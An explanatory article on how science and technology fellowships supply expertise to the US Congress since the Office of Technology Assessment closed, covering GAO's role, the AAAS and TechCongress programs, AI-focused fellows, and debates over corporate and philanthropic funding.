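# Technology and Science Fellowships in Congress after the Office of Technology Assessment

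## What Congress lost when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment

A congressional fellow works in an office of the United States Congress for a fixed term, usually about a year. Some fellows join a personal office, the staff of one senator or representative. Others join committee staff, who draft bills, run investigations and prepare hearings on the subjects their committee handles. A scientific society, nonprofit, foundation or company, rather than Congress, usually pays the fellows who come for their knowledge of science and technology. The two main programs are the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and TechCongress, which places technologists.

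The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress its own technical studies for more than two decades before it closed in 1995. Fellows now supply part of the advice that Congress lacks without it, and arguments about them tend to return to the OTA. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, linked the fellowships to the OTA in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. He thinks the fellowships do some good, but he asks why Congress borrows brain power from the private sector when it could hire its own. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn calls fellowships like TechCongress "a good start" and then argues for bringing the agency back.

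The dates show that fellows did not simply replace OTA. The AAAS fellowships began in 1973, a year after Congress passed the law creating OTA, and ran alongside OTA until the agency closed. TechCongress began twenty years after the closure.

### From a committee's request to a report

Federal spending on research rose in the 1960s, and the committees that oversaw it relied on expert witnesses from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took their advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. Representative Charles Mosher told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Both remarks appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

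Congress already had nonpartisan support agencies that served the institution as a whole. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answered members' questions and wrote background reports. The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audited federal programs. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 added OTA to assess technologies by studying what they can do, their likely good and bad effects, and the policy choices they raise.

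Studies usually began with a request from a committee chair, acting alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's governing board could also start a study, as could OTA's director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress had to persuade a committee chair or board member to pursue one.

The request then went to the Technology Assessment Board for approval. The board had six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, plus the director as a nonvoting member. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board also set OTA's policies and appointed the director for a term of up to six years. A council of ten outside experts and the heads of GAO and CRS advised the board when asked.

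Once the board approved a study, OTA's staff defined the question and recruited outsiders to help answer it. Contractors were hired early, partly to help decide what the study should cover, and their assignments often grew as it went on. An advisory panel brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The law required executive agencies to give OTA the information it requested, but barred OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities. Outside reviewers checked the draft. A full study could take eighteen months or more.

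OTA sent the finished report to the committee that had asked for it. Every member could get a summary, according to Transformer, and the act allowed OTA to publish its work unless national security or a few other grounds prevented it. OTA's reports set out options and the case for and against each, without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that this set OTA apart from the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that Congress also consults. The Academies generally try to bring experts to a consensus on what Congress should do, and many of its members do not want to be told. OTA's staff also testified, briefed committees and wrote shorter memoranda, so a committee did not always have to wait for the final report.

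All this was fairly cheap. OTA produced about 750 publications in 23 years, roughly 33 a year, though that total includes background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Congress gave the agency $2 million in 1974, its first budget year, and $21.3 million in 1995, its last full one. Adjusted for inflation, the budget peaked in 1992.

From 1985 to 1995, Congress capped OTA at 143 employees, and until 1991 the agency reported exactly that many. It then reported 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993, although the cap had not changed. The Congressional Research Service thinks OTA had probably started counting contractors, so it is safer to describe the agency as having a permanent staff of about 140, supplemented by a changing group of outside specialists.

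### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in November 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and the next year Congress stopped funding OTA. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that writes Congress's budget, argued for the cut on the House floor. He granted that OTA had "done a good job" and had solid professionals. But he argued that it duplicated other agencies, since CRS had a science division and GAO had scientists too, and that the National Academies or private contractors could do whatever else Congress needed.

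That complaint was much older than the Republican majority. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Democrat who chaired the equivalent Senate subcommittee, said he kept hearing from colleagues that OTA repeated other agencies' studies and that its reports ended up in a warehouse. OTA's slowness bothered even its supporters. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Committee on Science, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Studies that took eighteen months would sometimes miss the vote, and OTA's briefings and memoranda could only partly make up for that.

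The charge of bias is harder to settle. Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes OTA's rough first decade. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, worked to keep OTA out of partisan fights.

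In 1984, an OTA paper cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons sent it to three reviewers, who commended it, and OTA refused to withdraw it. In a paper of its own, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defense and accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Heritage also praised OTA's quality controls as equal to those of its sister agencies. Rush Holt, a physicist and former member of the House, later defended OTA, saying its analysts could see that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so."

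The episode gave Republicans a lasting grievance, but it is weak evidence that the agency was biased, since an honest finding that the shield would fail would have angered the same people. The structural complaint is stronger. One party controlled the House throughout OTA's working life, so most requests from House committees came through that party's chairs, even though the board was evenly split.

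OTA's defenders in 1995 included Republicans. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts into CRS. Henry Hyde backed him, noting that the plan would cut 50 of 190 jobs and about a third of the budget while preserving OTA's function. In the Senate, Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, disputed the argument that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. He said that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that CRS was busy with members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts themselves. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed the transfer, saying a merger would harm CRS, and the proposal never became law. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to close. It did not repeal the 1972 act, so the agency still exists in law, and a bipartisan group of House members introduced the latest bill to revive it in October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise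 office is underway*).

Accounts of the closure still divide along these lines. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls OTA "a resounding success" that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, shut down to the benefit of private industry. Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, and leaves out Sasser's complaints and Houghton's rescue attempt. Goldman, who also wants the agency back, gives the less flattering explanation that too few members ever used it. Her explanation fits OTA's design better, because a service that worked for committee chairs and a board of twelve had given most other members of Congress little reason to fight for it.

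### The cut in committee staff

OTA was a small part of the expertise that Congress gave up that year. House Republicans had campaigned on the *Contract with America*, which promised to cut committee staff by a third, and Gingrich did so in the rules the House adopted on the first day of the new Congress. CRS data charted in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) show that House committees employed 1,947 people in 1994 and 1,258 in 1995. The number never recovered, and in 2023 it was 1,170.

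Committee staff fell by 689 in a single year, nearly five times OTA's staff cap. Few of those people were scientists, but the loss of committee staff and the loss of OTA compounded each other, because committee staff had asked OTA for studies, read the results and turned them into questions for witnesses or language for a bill.

Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist and aide from 2020 to 2023, gives an example of what a committee can do when it has the staff it needs. A House Judiciary subcommittee spent sixteen months in 2019 and 2020 investigating competition in digital markets. It collected nearly 1.3 million documents from Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook and others, and interviewed more than 240 people. Lenhart writes that when the companies' chief executives testified, the detail of the questions caught them off guard.

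Personal offices could not make up for the loss of OTA. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which studied Congress's technical advice at Congress's request, found these offices overwhelmed by messages from constituents. Their budgets were fixed, so assigning more staff to answer mail left fewer to work on policy. A fellow paid by someone else naturally appeals to an office in that position, whether or not it ever had much use for OTA.

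### What remained, and what GAO added

Packard's claim that other agencies could do the same work did not hold up well at first. Congress used the National Academies more often for a while, then returned to its earlier level. GAO published its first technology assessment, on biometrics for border security, in November 2002, after Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial. By April 2020 it had produced sixteen. CRS kept answering members' questions, which was useful but a different service from an eighteen-month study with an outside panel.

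The larger change came in January 2019, when GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team started with 49 people and reached 116 in 2021, according to GAO (2022). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025. The team may now be smaller than that, because GAO as a whole has been shrinking. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that the agency's workforce would fall to 3,210 under its latest request, about a tenth below its level at the end of fiscal 2024. In 2026, Transformer put the team's size at "more than 100".

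GAO's team has roughly as many people as OTA's permanent staff did, but they do more kinds of work, including auditing federal science programs and running a laboratory that builds data tools. Between 2019 and early 2025, the team published 32 technology assessments, on subjects from fusion energy to generative AI, and 53 two-page explainers. GAO often begins an assessment on its own initiative so that it can serve several committees at once. Its fusion assessment went to four committees and eight individual members.

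GAO says it has "substantially closed" the gaps in technical support that the National Academy of Public Administration identified in 2019. Kosar calls GAO's team "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement for OTA. GAO also has a weaker legal basis for this work than OTA had. As of 2020, Congress had never written technology assessment into GAO's statute and instead directed the work through the reports that accompany annual spending bills.

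GAO differs most from OTA in its speed. Its science and technology team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, some within a day. That July, GAO's experts gave a committee chair comments on a draft AI bill in less than 24 hours. A fellow does similar work, but inside the office that is writing the bill.

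## How fellows are chosen, placed and put to work

Moore (2021), in *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, told a House committee that he founded TechCongress because of what happened before a 2013 House vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act. Travis Moore was then an aide to Representative Henry Waxman and had to recommend how Waxman should vote. He did not know what counted as personally identifiable information, or what it would mean for a company or the Department of Homeland Security to anonymize data. He looked for someone on the congressional staff who could explain, found nobody, and asked a tech company's lobbyist. He estimated that fewer than twenty of the nearly 3,500 legislative staff in Congress had a background in technology.

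TechCongress began in 2015 inside New America, a think tank. Moore modeled it on a fellowship, funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) introduced the first two fellows, who started in January 2016. John Costello, who had researched Chinese defense and security at a private firm, joined the majority staff of a House subcommittee on information technology. JC Cannon, who had spent 16 years at Microsoft, mostly working on privacy, joined the minority staff of a House subcommittee on health.

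The AAAS program also started small, with seven fellows in 1973, all in Congress, according to AAAS's *Program History*. Most of its growth since then has been elsewhere in government.

### Who can apply, and who decides

AAAS applicants need a doctorate in the natural or social sciences, medicine, computing or engineering. Engineers can instead apply with a master's degree and at least three years of work after earning it, according to the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology*. Current federal employees cannot apply.

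A scientist who wants to work in Congress usually applies to a professional society. About thirty societies sponsor most of the congressional fellows, and AAAS coordinates. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) sponsors two fellows a year. Its applicants must have a PhD in physics or a closely related field and belong to one of its member societies, and they submit a two-page letter, a résumé and three recommendations. The American Physical Society shares the online form but has its own selection committee, so a physicist can apply to both. At the American Geophysical Union, former fellows and members who have worked in policy read the applications and interview the finalists, according to AGU's *Review Process*. The mix of expertise that reaches Congress this way depends heavily on which societies sponsor fellows, regardless of what Congress is legislating on that year.

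TechCongress accepts fellows without a doctorate. Its early-career fellows need two to six years of experience, though people just finishing a technical graduate degree can also qualify. Senior fellows need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study. All must be US citizens. In *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (Bannan, 2021), Moore said the program looks for technical ability, skill at explaining technology to laypeople, teamwork, and a plan for using the year to change the course of a career. He advised applicants to start with the career plan. AAAS likewise describes its fellowship as an educational opportunity, so both programs choose people partly for what they might do afterwards.

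Plenty of technologists have applied to TechCongress. More than 200 applied in three weeks for the class that began with Costello and Cannon, and Moore counted 865 applicants to all of its programs in the year to April 2021. He said some were willing to take six-figure pay cuts.

The pay is still well above a junior congressional aide's. AIP offers its fellows $91,000 for the year. For 2027, TechCongress (2026) offers senior fellows $100,600 for a term from January to December. Early-career fellows finish in October and receive about $65,000 for the ten months, an annual rate of $78,000. Both programs also help with health insurance and moving costs.

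### How many reach Congress

AAAS chose 148 fellows for 2025–26, according to its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Of these, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress. The imbalance follows from who sponsors the placements. In 2023 AAAS sponsored more than 150 placements in the executive branch but only two in Congress, and societies like AIP sponsored the rest of the congressional placements. Six of the 38 fellows in Congress belonged to a special AI cohort, which leaves 32, or roughly one for each partner society.

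AAAS put the 2024–25 class at 281, so the class as a whole may have shrunk a good deal. But fellows in agencies can often renew for a second year, and that count may include some who had renewed.

For 2026–27, AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists Congress among the places where fellows serve but gives no numbers. The societies were still recruiting for that year. The American Geosciences Institute's *Fellowships*, for example, advertised a congressional place starting on September 1, 2026. A Congressional Research Service memo noted in 2019 that nobody kept a central list of congressional fellowships, and two years later Moore asked the House to set up a public register of fellows, their sponsors and their offices.

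TechCongress is smaller, but all its fellows go to Congress. It had two fellows in 2016, six in 2018 and fourteen in 2025. Christina You, a former intern, wrote in *What I Learned From One Year Interning at TechCongress* (2025) that the program hoped to place twenty in 2026. Sixteen arrived in January 2026, and fifteen appear in the program's list of placements. By Roll Call's count, the program had placed about 140 people by February 2026.

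### From orientation to an office

AAAS fellows bound for Congress and for federal agencies start together in September with a two-week orientation. The congressional fellows then interview with personal offices and committees until they find a place.

TechCongress's orientation lasts three weeks and deals only with Congress. According to TechCongress (2026), fellows in January 2026 learned which committees handle which subjects, how to write a memo and how to plan a hearing. Former fellows described their own work on data privacy and on holding companies accountable for their algorithms. The program then invited congressional staff to meet the fellows, who interviewed with offices through February and March. On that timetable, an early-career fellow whose term ends in October gets seven or eight months in a congressional office.

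Fellows can end up in offices they did not expect. Victoria Houed told Roll Call that she applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. David Shorr, who evaluated the program for TechCongress, found that some fellows had landed in dysfunctional offices, and that fellows wanted blunter advice from the program about where to go (Shorr, 2018, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*). For seven of the ten fellows he interviewed, the office had wanted a technologist because of its committee assignments.

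TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists fifteen fellows for 2026. Five work for senators, five for representatives, five for House committees and none for a Senate committee. TechCongress aims to split each class evenly between the parties and came close, with eight fellows working for Democrats and six for Republicans. The list does not give a party for the fellow at the House Appropriations Committee. Nine of the fifteen have AI in their portfolios.

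Committee fellows can often specialize. Alexander Koch works on export controls and semiconductors for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Stephen Duraiswamy, by contrast, works in the personal office of Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, and covers space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. Few people are experts in all of those subjects, and much of a job like his is ordinary staff work done by someone with a technical education. A few fellows work on Congress's own operations. La Chiara Landrum, for example, is helping the Appropriations Committee keep better track of its proceedings.

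### Letters, hearings and lobbyists

Most fellows spend little time writing laws. Of the ten Shorr interviewed, seven had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings, and five mentioned meetings in the office. Three had written internal memos or reports. Only two had worked on bills, which are harder to write and take longer to pass. The fellows disagreed about whether letters were worth the effort. One thought a letter could shame a company or agency into acting, but another thought an office that really cared should legislate.

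Crystal Grant, a geneticist, chose to work on oversight, which means checking what agencies and companies do, when she joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in 2020. Democrats were in the minority, and a bill had little chance. In *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Grant describes reading scientific papers, talking to researchers in Massachusetts and recruiting other members of Congress to support Warren's efforts. She worked on three bills, but none was introduced. She had more success examining the statistics that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to estimate the risk of dying from COVID. By her account, the agency then corrected its figures for people of color.

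Lars Erik Schönander, who became a fellow in 2024, spent more time on legislation because he worked for the Senate Small Business Committee. He read CRS reports to learn how a program worked, brought in outside experts, and wrote and rewrote bill text. He also analyzed data on a federal program that funds research at small companies, and used public records to find recipients with risky foreign ties. Senator Joni Ernst criticized one such company at a hearing. Schönander writes that staff can ask CRS for data analysis, but that data science is not its specialty.

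Fellows seem to be especially useful when lobbyists visit. Fellows and supervisors told Shorr that a technologist in the room could test what visitors said about their products. Some committee offices had an almost constant stream of such visitors. An aide who works beside a fellow has someone to check a lobbyist's answers, which Moore did not have in 2013.

Technical knowledge helps only if a fellow learns how an office works. One fellow admitted that at first he had probably made more work for his colleagues than he saved them, though others were doing substantial work within a month or two. One supervisor said fellows often failed to ask whether voters at home would notice or care about a policy. Another supervisor kept fellows off politically charged subjects, while a third thought fellows had better political instincts than people assumed. One of the fellows with the most policy experience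 attributed their success to being an activist more than a technologist.

A supervisor also told Shorr that, compared with TechCongress fellows, AAAS fellows struggled to get beyond their research specialties and knew less about government. That is one person's opinion in an evaluation that TechCongress arranged, and Shorr says he was not looking for the program's weaknesses. His interviews are therefore better evidence of the work fellows did than of its quality.

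In 2021 Moore asked Congress to let offices sponsor outside fellows for the security clearances needed for classified work. He also wanted the one-year ban on congressional staff lobbying their former offices to cover fellows.

AAAS fellows finish at the end of August. TechCongress's senior fellows can take an extra month after December to write about their experience and look for a job, and some fellows stay in Congress as permanent staff. Several people told Shorr that fellows were only starting to do their best work after a year, when most of them leave.

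### One fellow in a large investigation

It can be hard to isolate one fellow's contribution. Anna Lenhart, for example, was a 2020 fellow with the House antitrust subcommittee during its investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. TechCongress counts "helping draft" the subcommittee's report among its fellows' achievements.

The investigation began in 2019, before Lenhart arrived, so the subcommittee had already chosen its subject. A committee, unlike a fellow, can demand documents and call chief executives to testify, and its members decide what to publish in its name. The permanent staff had to keep the investigation going before, during and after any one fellow's term.

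Within that operation, a technologist could have read internal documents about how a product worked, explained them to the lawyers and suggested questions for the companies. Fellows commonly do this kind of work, and Lenhart knew oversight well enough that TechCongress had her help teach its 2026 class about hearings and a staffer's daily duties. The figures of nearly 1.3 million documents and more than 240 interviews cover the whole subcommittee's work. TechCongress does not say which parts of the report a fellow drafted, or which documents or interviews a fellow handled, so Lenhart can fairly be credited with taking part in a major investigation but not with a particular finding.

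### What the programs' claims amount to

The rest of TechCongress's list has the same problem. It credits fellows with helping to organize the Senate hearing where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified, and with managing an investigation into Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegations. It also credits them with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The hearing and the law are matters of public record, but the fellows' part in them is TechCongress's claim, and the list does not name the fellows or describe what they did.

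Some accounts give fellows too much credit. Moore told Bannan that a fellow had "drafted and introduced" the first bipartisan bill on facial recognition. A fellow may well have drafted it, but only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Staff work in Congress normally goes out under a member's name, and one fellow described success to Shorr as "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for." This makes claims about a fellow's work hard to prove or disprove.

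Moore has credited a Defense Department fellowship to different people. In January 2021 he told Bannan that two TechCongress fellows had teamed up to create it. That April he testified to the House that Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen had authored it. Both statements could be true, since fellows can write legislation that senators sponsor. Congress authorized the program in section 235 of the defense authorization act for 2020, which allows the department to place people with scientific and technical training in its own offices or in Congress for a year. The evidence for the fellows' role is Moore's account.

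## AI fellows and who pays for them

In July 2023 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had dinner with Sudip Parikh, the chief executive of AAAS, and asked whether its next class of fellows would include anyone working on AI. Senators were starting to write AI bills, and AAAS would not launch another class until September 2024. AAAS seldom built fellowships around a single issue, but Parikh agreed to try. Within a few weeks AAAS had added six AI fellows, known as the Rapid Response Cohort, to the more than 270 scientists and engineers it was placing that year. Bordelon (2023) reported this in the Politico article *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* and named the companies that helped pay.

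AAAS normally opens applications a year before a class starts. For this class, more than 130 people applied in two weeks. Kiri Wagstaff had spent 19 years applying machine learning to space exploration at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. She interviewed by video on August 15, received a job offer on August 18 and flew to Washington on August 30, according to Wagstaff (2026). She became an AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

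The other five went to Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden and Bill Cassidy and to the Senate Banking Committee. Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, were two of the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation. Five of the six fellows had doctorates, and two had worked for big technology companies.

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave about 35% of the money for the six AI fellows, enough to pay for about two of them. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including what Mundie called a "small amount" of his own. None of the five companies paid for AAAS's wider fellowship program that year. Mundie was advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI when he wrote to friends, many of whom ran such companies, to ask for money. He told Bordelon that the project was his own initiative, and OpenAI said he had not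 acted on its behalf.

AAAS has repeated the experiment, which began as an emergency measure. UC Santa Cruz (2024) announced that Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist, joined the majority staff of the Senate Appropriations subcommittee on energy and water in September 2024. The following year AAAS chose six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates, according to Wood (2025), and one of them, the cybersecurity researcher Guenevere Chen, went to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) explains that AAAS renamed the group the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI for 2026–27 and made it part of the regular application.

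The current funding for the AI fellows is less clear. AAAS named itself, a foundation and its partner societies among the sponsors of the whole 2025–26 class, but did not say who paid for the AI fellows. The 35% figure therefore describes only the first cohort.

### Whether the donors bought influence

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. He sees a conflict of interest whenever a fellow works in an office producing legislation that benefits the companies or industry funding the fellow's salary. By that definition, a conflict can exist even if nobody gives the fellow instructions. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, said the tech companies have long used money to tilt policy in their favor. Critics also feared that Congress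 would neglect rules against biased, discriminatory or inaccurate AI systems.

AAAS replied that the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where the fellow worked, and several of the companies said the same. These replies address the most basic concern, that a company might place a friendly engineer with a senator who was writing rules for it. AAAS had also pooled the companies' money, so no fellow was funded by just one company.

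But Mundie shaped the program before anyone picked a fellow. An adviser to two of the donors, he proposed the subject, the timing and the kind of office to target, and according to Bordelon he coordinated much of the rest. People from industry have also had some part in selection since. Chen said that corporate technology chiefs took part in her interviews in 2025, alongside former fellows, lawyers and scientists. Wood does not name their companies, which may have had no connection to any donor.

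The senators' offices responded that the senator sets the policy. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said nobody should doubt that he would stand up to industry. A Wyden aide said the senator set the direction of his office's technology work. This answer is good when a senator already has a firm position, but weaker on technical details. If an office is considering three versions of a testing requirement, the fellow may be the only person there who can tell which one a company could easily evade.

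The better defense of fellows is that an office without them may rely on lobbyists instead. Moore, who once had to rely on a company's lobbyist, argues that technologists are "firmer checks on special interests." Even a fellow whose salary comes partly from Microsoft works for the senator, unlike the company's lobbyist.

The critics in Bordelon's report showed that the arrangement had an inherent conflict of interest, which is reason enough to prefer other funding, but they did not show that the fellows gave bad advice. None of them pointed to a provision that a fellow had weakened or a bill that a fellow had stalled. Such evidence would be hard to find, since fellows' work usually goes out under a member's name.

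Some corporate sponsorship was much more direct. In 2023 the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy group, called the arrangement probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no say over the fellows or their offices. Graves still considered the fellowships run by AAAS and TechCongress a valuable stopgap.

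### Horizon and the argument over long-term risks

Heinrich and Rounds already had fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service when the AAAS fellows arrived. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

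The complaint was mostly about Open Philanthropy's ideas. It had long worried that future AI could threaten human survival. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows it paid for would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also argued that licensing advanced AI, a policy popular with people who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns, would entrench the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

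Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the program did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, or steer fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but spare smaller competitors.

There is some evidence against the claim about screening. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks," but in the same document it said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The line about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's description of the program. A funder can still influence Congress without screening anyone, by paying for more people to work on the subjects it cares about. Whether that is a distraction depends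 on how serious the risks are, which Raji and Open Philanthropy disagreed about.

### TechCongress's money and its AI fellows

TechCongress also started with money from a technology fortune, that of its first backer, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. By December 2023, according to Bordelon, it had been an independent nonprofit for two years, turning down corporate money and relying on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations.

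TechCongress' rules are now stricter than those behind the Rapid Response Cohort. Its *About Us* states that it takes no money from companies, that no funder supplies more than 25% of its budget, and that funders have no influence over how fellows are chosen, trained or placed. The cap alone might have allowed the AAAS arrangement, since five companies shared the 35% and each may have given less than 25%. The ban on corporate money would have ruled out that arrangement, but not a personal gift from someone like Hoffman.

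Grants from the Packard Foundation are one example of what replaced the early money. The foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists a three-year grant of $450,000 to TechCongress in 2023 and a 40-month grant of the same amount in 2026, both for general support rather than work on a chosen subject.

Many of the fellows still come from industry. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* introduces people who had worked at Google, on Microsoft's AI platform and at Instagram. The Instagram engineer, Lauren Luo, had built systems to help the company respond to consent orders, binding settlements with regulators. Someone with that background knows what a privacy rule requires of a company's software, which is hard to learn elsewhere.

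In 2023, TechCongress fellows worked on AI policy for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and Senator John Thune. TechCongress (2025) credits its fellows with supporting Thune's AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act, which he worked on with Klobuchar. The bill would have required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems and self-certify the safety of riskier ones.

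Most of the nine fellows with AI portfolios in 2026 also cover other subjects. Jeremy Yu works on data centers and power lines for Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican. Yalini Prabhakaran covers AI, antitrust, surveillance and intellectual property for the Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee. Evan Straka studies AI and the future of work for Senator Mark Warner and, according to TechCongress, also helps develop ways for congressional staff to use AI in their research. Fellows sometimes continue this work in permanent jobs. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that Connor Sandagata, a 2025 fellow, became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, covering AI, export controls and data center permits.

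### An AI fellowship outside Congress

In 2024 TechCongress ran a fellowship devoted entirely to AI, but it was for federal agencies rather than Congress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given the agencies many tasks on AI, and TechCongress offered to lend them specialists for a year. It first called the program the AI Safety Fellowship and later the AI Security Fellowship. The stipend was $190,000, nearly twice what TechCongress is offering its senior congressional fellows for 2027.

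Applicants needed about seven years of work or postgraduate study in AI or a related field. They could expect to start in August or September 2024, possibly at the Departments of Commerce, State, Energy or Homeland Security. TechCongress listed duties such as preparing threat assessments, advising agencies' chief AI officers and helping engineers design automated tests of what AI models can do. Fellows had to sign a statement that they had no conflict of interest, which also covered their partners' and dependents' financial interests.

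Moore told Bordelon in December 2023 that TechCongress avoided fellowships built around particular technologies, and that it was a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on crypto. About half a year later, however, TechCongress was recruiting people to work only on AI. It presented the program as a stopgap that would show agencies why they should hire such people themselves, and promised not to run it again. TechCongress had run a similar temporary program in 2020, when fellows helped the House move its work online, and the House then set up a permanent digital service. TechCongress also invited specialists in climate technology, criminal justice and space science for its 2026 congressional class, so its preference for generalists seems to have softened.

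President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, when fellows who had started on schedule were four or five months into their year. It is unclear whether they finished the year or whether any agency kept them on. TechCongress still lists the 2020 digital fellowship among its programs, but not this one.

### What fellows must disclose

According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Fellows must follow the ethics rules of the chamber where they work and any rules their sponsor adds.

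AAAS's *Applicant Agreements & Signature*, which applicants for the 2023 class had to accept, requires fellows to serve the office that hosts them and give no special consideration to anyone who helps pay them, including AAAS. Fellows who come from companies must resign instead of taking leave, but university researchers do not have to, so Chen could plan her return to teaching while she worked for Klobuchar. Fellows may have to leave the boards of groups that lobby Congress, and they need permission to publish anything about their work or to accept a speaking fee. They must also disclose possible conflicts of interest, although having one does not disqualify them.

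These rules cover a fellow's current ties, but the agreement doesn't limit where a fellow can work next. In 2021, Moore proposed banning fellows from lobbying their former offices for one year, but that ban would still have let them go straight to work for a donor or lobby other congressional offices.

Moore's more ambitious proposal was a public register that would have shown, for every fellow paid from outside, the amount, the original source of the money and any organization that had passed it along. Horizon, for example, gave AAAS $150,000 toward the Rapid Response Cohort from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds." Open Philanthropy had been Horizon's main early backer, so some of its money may have reached AAAS's fellows through Horizon and then AAAS. A similar register for the Senate, where all six of those fellows worked, would have made that easy to see, but Moore proposed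 his for the House.

The House does not seem to have acted on the idea quickly. In October 2023 David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was still calling for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." It is less clear what happened to the lobbying proposal.

### A fellowship from the crypto industry

In January 2026 the American Innovation Project, a nonprofit funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced a congressional fellowship. The Block's *American Innovation Project launches fellowship to bring crypto expertise to Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that recent college graduates would take an online course on crypto, AI, biotechnology and defense technology, then spend a year with members of both parties on the House Financial Services and Agriculture Committees.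 The nonprofit would pay for everything.

Both committees had approved the Clarity Act the previous summer, before the full House passed it. The bill would divide oversight of crypto between two federal regulators, and the Senate was working on its own version. Talks in the Senate Banking Committee broke down that month after Coinbase withdrew its support. The fellowship's backers therefore had a direct stake in a bill recently approved by the committees where they wanted to place fellows.

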